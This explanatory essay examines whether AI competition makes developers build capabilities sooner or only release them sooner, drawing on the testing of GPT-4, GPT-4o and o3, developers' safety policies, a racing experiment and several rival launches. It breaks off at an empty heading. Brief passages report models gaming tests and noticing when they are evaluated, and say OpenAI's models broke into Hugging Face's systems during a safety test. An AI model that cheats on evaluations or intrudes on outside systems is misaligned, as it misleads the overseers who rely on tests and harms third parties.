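# Capability timelines and deployment timelines under competitive pressure in AI

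## What is the difference between building a capability sooner and releasing it sooner?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models that exist at a given time, released or not. These companies compete for customers, researchers and computer chips, and the United States and China compete as states. Many people who study AI say that this competition "speeds up AI". Some mean that companies test a finished model less and release it sooner, while others mean that companies build the model sooner. Many mean both without saying so, even though evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

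In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) write that rivalry may make developers "skimp on safety research" and can also lead companies to build potentially dangerous capabilities faster than they otherwise would, as each tries to outdo the rest. Skimping on safety research brings a launch forward if that research would have delayed the release of a finished model, but it doesn't mean the model was built any sooner. The second effect changes when the dangerous capability first exists. In their executive summary, they instead write that competition induces producers to "deploy AI products more quickly", which concerns only launches.

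Some publications discuss faster development and faster release together without separating them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for a model launched in March 2023, groups declining safety standards and "accelerated AI timelines" under the label "acceleration risk". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as "rapidly developing, deploying, and applying AI systems", although these three activities happen at different times. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes companies that put development speed ahead of careful testing and, a few lines later, a company that cuts testing to deploy sooner.

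*Racing* means acting faster than one otherwise would because a rival firm or state might get there first. People can race without good reason. A post by the research group AI Impacts distinguishes contests that actually reward speed from cases where people are just racing. How much AI rewards speed is uncertain. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, reasoned that careful development takes time and money that a company could have spent on building faster, so a company gives up the most by being careful when being first brings the largest advantage. They also acknowledged that late entrants to a market often do better than the pioneer, in which case the pressure to hurry is weak. The contest may also have no end point, so that competitors can only try to stay ahead.

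### From training run to launch

A model goes through several stages before its public release. The developer first pre-trains it to predict the next word across a vast body of text, then trains it further. For GPT-4, this further training included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters rank the model's answers and the developer trains it toward the ones they prefer. Staff may already be using the model by this point. According to its release announcement, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for support, sales, content moderation and programming before anyone outside could buy access. Testers, some on staff and some from outside, look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. The stages overlap a good deal, and testers often work on versions that the developer is still training.

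*Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model in its own work, including AI research, before or without public release. Some authors apply the term to any system available only inside the company, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) reserves it for models that do privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining core infrastructure, and calls the others "unreleased models". The difference matters because a model that helps to build its successor is, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) puts it, "upstream" of whatever the company releases later, while an idle model has no such effect. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) also allows for systems that a company uses for their whole lifetime without offering them to anyone.

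Two dates and an interval describe the sequence. The *capability date* is the date on which a model with a given ability first exists inside any developer. The *release date* is the date on which people outside the developer can first use a model with that ability. Between them lies the *release lag*, and the part of the lag in which staff or outside evaluators test the model is the *testing window*. By definition:

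release date = capability date + release lag

This equation is true by definition. It is useful because anything that changes a release date must change at least one of the two terms on the right.

Both claims about racing are counterfactual: they compare the actual world with one in which rivalry is weaker. Write C and L for the actual capability date and lag, and C′ and L′ for the same quantities in the less competitive world. Racing then brings the release forward by

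(C′ − C) + (L′ − L)

The *capability claim* is that racing leads developers to build a capability sooner. The *release claim* is that racing leads developers to test less, which shortens the time between building a model and releasing it, and so brings the release date forward. A launch can therefore come early without any cut in testing, if the model was built early.

Whether competition gets a capability built sooner depends heavily on what the less competitive world looks like. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, a more fragmented industry shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed, so total speed rises. This result is purely about when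 AGI is built, not when it is released. But Vipra and Korinek describe a way that less competition can speed up development, because a few large firms earning monopoly profits can afford bigger training runs than many small firms with thin margins. The disagreement depends on whether the pool of resources is fixed. If concentration enlarges it, a world with fewer rivals might reach a given capability sooner than a more competitive one.

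Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, build the date identity into a formal model. Two firms each choose a development speed between zero and one, and whatever a firm builds becomes public after a fixed lag L, so the capability it has on the market at time t is the capability it had internally at t − L. Because L is fixed, a firm can race only by building faster, not by testing less. The lag still matters because it hides a firm's current speed from its rival. If both firms have been developing at a slower pace g and one secretly switches to full speed, it gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can see the change. With a six-month lag and a half-speed pace, that lead is three months of full-speed work. For a middle range of disaster risk, mutual restraint holds only if L is short enough.

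### GPT-4 and the ceiling on what shorter testing can save

OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training. According to the System Card, training ended "in August of 2022". The release announcement names a model version ending in 0314, and Willison (2023), a software developer who keeps a dated log of AI news, quoted the announcement on 14 March 2023. The lag could be about two weeks shorter or longer than seven months, depending on when in August training ended. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* also gives seven months, counted from the end of pre-training. That is almost certainly what OpenAI meant by "finished", since fine-tuning went on for months afterwards.

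OpenAI already had GPT-4 in August 2022. If it had been in more of a hurry and released the model after one month, GPT-4 would have come out in September, about six months earlier than it did and before ChatGPT, which appeared that November. The earlier release would not have changed when OpenAI built the model.

Rushing after training could have brought GPT-4's release forward by at most seven months, since the model did not exist before then. The System Card describes six months of "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" (an earlier version said eight). The announcement says OpenAI spent six months aligning the model using lessons from adversarial testing and ChatGPT, and Fortune (2023) described the same six months as fine-tuning "for safety and ease-of-use". Some of that work was testing and some was the ordinary work of turning a text predictor into a product, so cutting tests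 alone would have saved less than seven months. OpenAI did not publish the split, so how long testing alone took is unknown, though it cannot have been more than seven months.

For any model, shorter testing can bring the release forward by at most the lag between building the model and releasing it. Redwood Research's other example of a long lag is o1, an OpenAI reasoning model that the company kept secret for ten months. Redwood Research adds that lags have since become short, largely because of competition. When the lag is already short, shorter testing can save little time.

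Nor do the savings add up from one model to the next. Take a developer, with invented numbers, that finishes a new model every twelve months and holds each one for six. If it cuts the hold to one month, every release comes five months earlier, and the tenth model is still only five months early. Now leave the hold alone and let racing shorten the building time from twelve months to ten. The tenth model then arrives at month 100 instead of month 120, twenty months early, and the gain keeps growing. (The two effects separate this neatly only if building the next model does not depend on having released the last one. It may, through revenue or through what rivals learn.)

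Building a capability sooner could save much more time than releasing it sooner, because the only limit is the time until the capability would otherwise have arrived. This matters most for forecasts of *transformative AI*, meaning AI able to change the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. If such a system would exist in fifteen years without racing, shorter testing might bring its release forward by some months, while faster building could in principle bring it forward by years. To do so, racing would have to raise *effective compute* sooner. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. A developer that doubles its computing power and also finds a method needing half as much computation has four times the effective compute.

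A release date can also move later while the capability date stays the same. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies sometimes delayed a model in those two markets, or never offered it there. A European customer waiting for a model that Americans are already using is waiting only for its release, because the model has already been built.

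### The four combinations

Either claim can be true without the other, and the four possibilities would leave different traces.

| | Racing brings capability dates forward | Racing leaves capability dates alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing shortens testing** | Both claims true. Testing windows shrink and models exist earlier. Releases come forward by the sum of the two effects. | Release claim alone. Testing windows shrink. Releases come forward once, by no more than the old lag. Internal progress keeps its former pace. |
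| **Racing leaves testing alone** | Capability claim alone. Models exist earlier after the usual tests. Releases come forward by the same amount, unless developers hold models back. | Neither claim true. Both dates fall where they would have fallen with less rivalry, however loudly companies talk of a race. |

Seeing the difference in data requires a measure of how capable models are. A *capabilities index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI; Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months and 8 points on average, so the closed frontier has been gaining very roughly two points a month. If all developers cut three months from the time between building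 a model and releasing it, the best public score at that pace would run about six points above its old path and then climb at the same rate as before. If racing made developers build faster, the score would climb at a faster rate than it would with less competition.

If competition leads developers to build a capability sooner but not to release it sooner, outsiders may have the hardest time noticing. A developer racing to build an AI system that can do AI research has a reason to keep the system for itself. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half expected laboratories to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and the researchers were guessing about the future. Still, if the half who expected internal use are right, capabilities would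 arrive sooner while the lag before release grew, and the public record of releases might look normal or even show a slowdown.

Competition might change neither the date a capability is built nor the date it is released. Rivalry could make each firm work harder but also split talent and chips among more firms, and the two effects could cancel out. Fast progress would then be due to cheaper chips, more investment and good research ideas, all of which might have happened with fewer competitors.

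A launch that comes six months earlier than expected isn't enough to show which of these explanations is right. An observer also needs to know when the developer finished the model and have some record of how long testing took, and companies only occasionally publish both.

### Why a capability date is a blur

The date a capability first exists depends on which ability one has in mind, because developers keep training a model before release. The System Card distinguishes GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had fine-tuned only to follow instructions, from GPT-4-launch, which had months of further work. According to OpenAI, the model's capabilities seem to come mainly from pre-training, and RLHF does not improve exam performance. GPT-4's ability to score around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam therefore dates from around August 2022. Its truthfulness improved later. On TruthfulQA,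 which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large gain came after RLHF. The System Card reports accuracy of about 60 per cent, against 30 per cent for an earlier version. GPT-4 therefore gained that ability at some point in the seven months before release.

Abilities of the same model can also have different release dates. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4's image input at launch but released only text input that day.

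A model can also have abilities that nobody has noticed yet. OpenAI wrote at launch that it was "constantly discovering new and exciting tasks" that GPT-4 could handle, and Vipra and Korinek recall that GPT-3 turned out to be able to write code, though OpenAI had not trained it to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that even if a developer has a good procedure for finding latent capabilities, failing to find one does not prove that it is absent. Because the capability date marks when an ability exists, not when somebody finds it, a discovery made after release moves the recorded date earlier, sometimes by months.

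A capability date is best given as a range for a named ability. If the model has the ability by launch, the range runs at most from the end of pre-training to the release, which was seven months for GPT-4. An error of that size could be larger than the estimated cut in a company's testing time, but it would matter little to a claim that racing has brought transformative AI forward by five years.

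## Has competition shortened safety testing before release?

People who tested OpenAI's models say they had far less time to test later models than they had for GPT-4, which the company released about seven months after training it. Most spoke to journalists anonymously. Their accounts are fairly good evidence of how long testing took, but weaker evidence of why it got shorter.

### From six months to days

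In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a single week. The article's main sources, three anonymous people familiar with the matter, said that members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry a new testing procedure so that the model could launch in May, on a date OpenAI's leaders had set. One said the company planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the launch was safe. Two former employees also complained under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, an engineer, described a pattern of rushed safety work, but he had left in February and so could not have seen the GPT-4o tests.

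OpenAI and its critics agree that testing lasted a week, so the figure is probably right, but they disagree about what it means. A member of the company's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed the figure and said the time was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the schedule had been "squeezed". A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

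According to the preparedness team member, team and company leaders saw in April that time would be tight. They agreed that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team member said staff held dry runs for a few weeks and lined up human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, so that they could begin as soon as the model was ready. Staff also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on test results, that it would have little time to study them.

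So OpenAI had fixed the launch date, and an alarming result would have changed which version it released, but not necessarily when. The week of testing was the time left between the end of training and the launch. If training runs late, testing time can shrink even if the release is not brought forward. Competition might still have led OpenAI to choose a date in May, but nobody quoted in the article says that it did.

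In April 2025, eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, told the Financial Times that they had "just days" to evaluate new models, when they would normally have had several months, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* identifies the new model as o3, a reasoning model, and reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months. One person recalled that testers did not find dangerous capabilities in GPT-4 until two months into that period, Windows Central reported. Testers with only days would presumably have missed them. A current tester told the newspaper that the new approach was "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

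Some complaints were about how thorough the tests were. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models (training them further on specialised data) to test how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Part of this can be checked without relying on an anonymous source. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned GPT-4o on a biological task and none for newer models.

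Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automated tests had saved time. A former technical employee had criticised the company for testing *checkpoints*, versions of a model saved during training, instead of the version that customers would use. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also argued that no common standard required fine-tuning tests, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did.

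By July 2026 outside testers were making similar complaints, though the testing periods they were used to were already shorter. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some had much less time before release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios did not say how many testers were affected or which companies had cut their time, so this is the weakest of the accounts on how long testers were given. Its named sources describe other obstacles.

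These figures are not directly comparable. GPT-4's six months of testing overlapped with fine-tuning, so the model kept changing while testers examined it. GPT-4o's week covered one formal round of tests, and the team had already tested an earlier version. The 2026 complaints concern outsiders, who may get a model after the developer's own staff have spent weeks on it. The fall in testing time is therefore likely to be smaller than "six months to days" suggests. Still, eight people who had done or seen the work all said that testing time had shrunk, and OpenAI's defence was that it now needed less time. It seems fairly safe to conclude that testing windows at OpenAI became much shorter between 2023 and 2025, but it is much less clear whether the same happened at other companies.

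### Is rivalry the reason?

The Financial Times' sources blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Testers know how many days they had, but they may not know why executives chose a release date. A company with no close rival could also hurry, for example to earn revenue sooner or to keep a promise to investors.

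OpenAI attributes its shorter testing to automation. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two kinds of tests. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that stand in for a dangerous ability, with a score set in advance that would suggest the model has it. "Deep dives" include work by human experts, outside assessments and laboratory studies. Every model the framework covers goes through the automated tests. If a model scores below the preset level, the Safety Advisory Group may decide that no further testing is needed. Under this procedure, testing could take only a few days by design.

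How much a quicker test misses depends on its sensitivity, not directly on the number of days. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, put this into a formula. Suppose a model's true level of danger is y, above some threshold y*, and the tests detect danger at a constant rate r per unit of danger. The chance that testers miss the crossing is

exp(−r(y − y*))

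If the model is one unit past the threshold and the test's sensitivity, r, is 2, testers miss it about 14 per cent of the time. Halving r raises that to about 37 per cent. A hurried test that halves r therefore reduces safety a lot, but an automated test that takes a tenth of the time and keeps r at 2 does not reduce it. Bova and colleagues name competition between laboratories as one cause of poor testing, but they assume this in their theory and did not observe it in any company.

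Automated tests are most useful while models are failing them. Once a model passes, people have to find out whether it is dangerous in practice, which is slow. When Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy, it explained that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios that models have also started to cheat on tests and to notice when someone is evaluating them. These are all reasons to test for longer. Automation therefore explains some of the shortening, but not why human testers who wanted more time didn't get it.

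Another possible explanation for shorter testing is that each new model is a smaller step. OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A small update needs less testing than a new generation because most of the earlier results still apply. For example, a hypothetical company might go from releasing one model a year after 26 weeks of tests to releasing twelve a year after one week each. Testing time per model would fall from 26 weeks to one, but total testing time per year would fall only by about half.

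Frequent testing can make each test less thorough, though, even without competitive pressure. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company once required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements. In October 2024 it doubled the interval to six months, or a fourfold rise in effective compute, because the tighter schedule had led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

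Smaller steps between models may explain some short testing windows, but they are a poor explanation for o3's. In the framework it published days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI gave the step from o1 to o3 as its example of a "generational model improvement". By that description, results from testing o1 should have counted for less in assessing o3. Even if research made more frequent updates possible, OpenAI still had to decide to release each one promptly, and competition may have affected that decision.

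Cost explains limited testing well, but it explains short testing periods less well. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request to build a harder cybersecurity benchmark using serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Large tests also use more and more computing power. An evaluator with too little money runs fewer or worse tests, but the evaluator's lack of money gives the developer no reason to offer fewer days for testing.

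Limited access can further reduce how much testing outside researchers can do in a short window. They often share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, which they reach before they can run a large evaluation. Chan attributes this to companies giving access voluntarily, which means testers have to stay on good terms with them and can't insist on more. On this account, short windows and poor access have the same cause, which is that nobody can require the companies to do better. This is compatible with racing, since a company in a hurry can easily cut outside testing if no rule prevents it, but secrecy or indifference could also lead a company to do so.

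Some testing may also have moved to an earlier stage. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, so outsiders should examine it well before release. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If developers follow Hobbhahn's advice, the time spent testing just before release will become a poor measure of how much testing a model has had.

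None of the alternative explanations fully accounts for the shorter testing of o3, the case with the best evidence. Automation explains part of the reduction, and the others mostly explain why testing was shallow or why outsiders in particular were short of time. Given the sources' direct statements about rivals, competition more likely than not shortened o3's testing, though how much of the reduction it caused is unknown. Competition does not always prevent delays. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 because of concerns about hackers, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

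### Competitors in the companies' safety policies

Executives rarely explain publicly why they allowed a given number of days for testing, but they have put in writing how a rival's behaviour could change their own precautions.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line at the time. The framework itself gives fuller conditions than this announcement. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released such a system. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and publicly acknowledges the change. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the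 rival's and share information to support that claim.

The clause is about safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring how customers use it, and does not mention how long testing should take. It could still shorten the release lag, because a company that requires fewer safeguards has less to build and check before launch. A less noticed passage in the framework applies to ordinary decisions. It lists the existing risk from other companies' models among the factors the Safety Advisory Group weighs when deciding whether safeguards are good enough. OpenAI did not attach the same conditions to this factor or promise an announcement when it is used.

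Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the new version, Anthropic separated the steps it plans to take regardless of what others do from more ambitious steps for the whole industry. It wrote of the industry-wide steps that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen".

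In an appendix, Anthropic describes what it will do in certain competitive situations. Its promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, which in this version means models that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise ends once Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level has contained the risk, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary.

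The appendix contains no promise to delay when a careless competitor is level or ahead, the case that worries people most about racing. In July 2026, Anthropic added in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which expresses an attitude and is much weaker than a commitment.

Anthropic also attributed the change to capability thresholds that had proved ambiguous and a political climate hostile to regulation. Some of the protections it had once envisaged might be impossible for any company to achieve alone, even without competitors. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

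These documents show that two leading developers expect competition to put pressure on their precautions and have planned for it. They don't show that either company shortened a test for that reason. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went somewhat further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real". He thinks companies partly counteract this by copying each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. Amodei has an interest in the claim because he is arguing for legislation that would bind Anthropic's competitors too, but it is still unusual for the head of a company in the race to make it.

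### An experiment with Safe and Unsafe choices

Researchers cannot assign real companies more or fewer rivals and watch what happens to their testing. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a simplified race between pairs of people online. Each person played a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time and could see what the other had done before. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also paid a small amount:

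| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player further ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split the prize. Only a player who won or tied risked a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who chose Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 per cent chance of losing everything.

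The researchers had preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but found no significant difference. People's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The researchers later added a third group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent.

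The prize may help to explain the first failure. Consider a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe ties and earns 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins by half a step and would collect 110.4, less the chance of a setback. That chance is about 7 per cent with the 60 per cent maximum and 10 per cent with the 90 per cent maximum, so the expected earnings are about 103 and 99. One Unsafe move is very profitable either way, and the difference between the two groups is small. (Real players did not know how long the race would last, and a rival could retaliate.)

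The results that gave the paper its title came from an exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the planned tests. It covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. In the fullest statistical model, for a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round.

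The evidence about falling behind is weaker and does not fully support the claim that it drives unsafe development. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the model left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, a lead slightly raised the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

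A more basic limit is that the experiment can't show how competition affects testing. Every participant had a rival and the same incentive to win, and only the maximum risk varied. No group played alone or against weaker competition for comparison. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this, and also warn that their results are associations which don't isolate the effect of a rival's move. Unlike the participants, real developers face several competitors, regulators and reputational damage. Much of the harm from an unsafe model would also fall on outsiders, whereas in the game it fell only on the player who took the risk.

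The tendency to copy a rival's last move may carry over to companies. The researchers modelled the game with four strategies, including Conditionally Safe, which begins with Safe and then copies the rival's last move. The companies' competitor clauses resemble this strategy, though OpenAI promises to stay above its rival's level of protection and Anthropic does not promise to copy anyone's bad behaviour. In the model, Conditionally Safe was the only stable strategy when the maximum risk was 90 per cent. At 10 and 60 per cent, the stable strategies all began with Unsafe. If AI developers bear only a small part of the risk they create, their position is closer to the low-risk game, and they may find it hard to sustain a policy of starting out careful and then responding to rivals.

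### Short tests and capability dates

Choosing Unsafe in the game sped up development itself. When testers were given "just days" to test o3, however, OpenAI had already built it or had a nearly finished version, so the short window could bring forward only its release. It could also leave a dangerous ability undiscovered until after the launch, which would make the ability's recorded date too late.

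Testing can delay later capabilities if the developer has to finish it before using the model for its own research. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research and development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added such a wait to a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project and found that it would delay superintelligence by about 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers meanwhile keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If competition led a company to drop such a wait, its next models could arrive sooner.

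The reports about GPT-4o and o3 concern tests before a public launch. They don't mention OpenAI's own staff having to wait for such tests before using a model, and staff were already using GPT-4 before its launch. The fact that OpenAI tested o3 for days instead of months is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect the model after o3 any earlier.

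## Have rivals' launches brought releases forward?

A company can release a model sooner without cutting any tests. It may be holding back a finished model, or a working prototype that it doesn't yet want to sell, and may decide to release it because a competitor has launched one. Launch dates are public, so outsiders can compare what a company had before a rival's launch with what it released afterwards.

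If a company already had a model when its rival launched, that launch can't have caused it to build the model sooner, though years of earlier rivalry might have. It is harder to tell whether the company released the model early, because the release may have been due that week anyway and companies seldom publish their plans.

### ChatGPT, Bard and the first Claude

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not turned it into a product for the general public. According to *Gemini 3*, a podcast episode from the law firm Paul, Weiss, LaMDA was fluent enough that Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed it was sentient.

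After ChatGPT came out, Google declared an internal emergency, or "code red", because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, thought the chatbot could threaten Google's search business, according to Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's release.

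Google therefore had a model that could hold an open-ended conversation at least 22 months before Bard opened, and ChatGPT's launch did not bring that ability forward. This does not show that Google had a chatbot fit to release. In a 2025 interview that Goldman quotes, Pichai said that in late 2022 Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues" and that people would not have accepted it from Google.

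Pichai also said that "in a different world", which seems to mean one without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". It isn't clear what date he was counting from. If he meant a few months after November 2022, that is about when Bard opened, so ChatGPT hardly changed the date. If he meant a few months after Bard's actual launch, ChatGPT brought Bard forward by a few months.

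Pichai has some incentive to suggest that Google was nearly ready, since the alternative is that a much smaller company took it by surprise. The order of events points to a larger effect than he suggests. Google kept LaMDA from the general public for eighteen months, declared an emergency when ChatGPT appeared, and opened a chatbot within four months. ChatGPT probably brought Bard's release forward, perhaps by some months, but nobody can reliably estimate how many without a launch plan from before November 2022.

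Mistakes in Google's later products are weaker evidence of haste than they may seem. In early 2024, its Gemini model produced historically inaccurate pictures, such as black Vikings. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) traces that failure to an attempt to make the images less toxic. Google had done extra safety work but done it badly, which can happen with or without a deadline.

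Anthropic was also holding back a model when ChatGPT came out. In *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had since begun to deploy Claude because "the gap between it and the public state of the art" had narrowed. Anthropic opened general access on 14 March, some nine to twelve months after training the model.

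Most of that delay seems to have been deliberate. Anthropic said it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities and tried to be careful about demonstrating them. Once other companies had released models nearly as good, releasing Claude would reveal less that was new. ChatGPT, which Anthropic didn't name, was the best-known of those models.

On this explanation, rivals' launches brought Claude's release forward, but Anthropic was not racing. Anthropic says it released Claude after rivals' public models had nearly caught up. In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to be near the front in capabilities but not at it, to avoid speeding up the race. A company following that rule would release sooner whenever its rivals did, even if it did not want to win.

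Anthropic may have released Claude when it did because it needed money. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic core views on AI safety* recalled that Claude's first limited deployment came about two months after the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that the commenter called Anthropic's biggest funder, and about a month before Google invested in Anthropic. This is one person's recollection. But FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, only nineteen days before ChatGPT came out, so the timing of Claude's release fits a shortage of funds about as well as a response to OpenAI.

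### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that cost far less to use than OpenAI's comparable models. In a post eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive for its price, welcomed the new competitor and added, "We will pull up some releases." BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* (2025) reproduced the post, and Silicon UK's *OpenAI’s Altman Promises ‘Much Better’ Models After DeepSeek Reveal* described it as a promise to fast-track releases.

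This is the most direct statement by the head of an AI company linking a rival's launch to the company's own release dates, at least among these episodes. Altman later said that DeepSeek had also triggered a code red inside OpenAI, Fortune (2025) reported. But he did not say which releases would move, and the public release dates provide little evidence that any did.

BGR guessed that Altman meant o3, which OpenAI had unveiled in December 2024. Altman said then that a smaller version, o3-mini, would come out around the end of January and the full o3 shortly afterwards. On 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, he announced that OpenAI had finalized o3-mini and would ship it in about two weeks. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January but did not release the full o3 until April, later than originally planned.

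OpenAI released o3-mini on schedule and o3 late. Altman had also been hinting at new products before R1 caused any alarm in Silicon Valley. In a 20 January post quoted by Futurism, he told followers that OpenAI had "some very cool stuff" for them but asked them to lower their expectations.

OpenAI may instead have hurried deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, which it launched on 2 February. It had given no public date for that product, so the launch could have moved by days or weeks without outsiders knowing. Altman's promise is therefore good evidence that OpenAI wanted to release sooner, but weak evidence that it did so.

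Altman's promise concerned only launches. According to Windows Central (2025), he indicated that OpenAI would continue with its existing research roadmap. If it did, R1 had little effect on when OpenAI would develop future capabilities.

R1 may have influenced what OpenAI released more than when. Within days, Altman said the company had been on the wrong side of history about open-source AI and needed a new strategy, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). OpenAI published models with downloadable weights that August. Without DeepSeek it might have published them later or not at all, but the release came six months after Altman's remarks, a long time in this industry, and several other companies had released strong open models by then.

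### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

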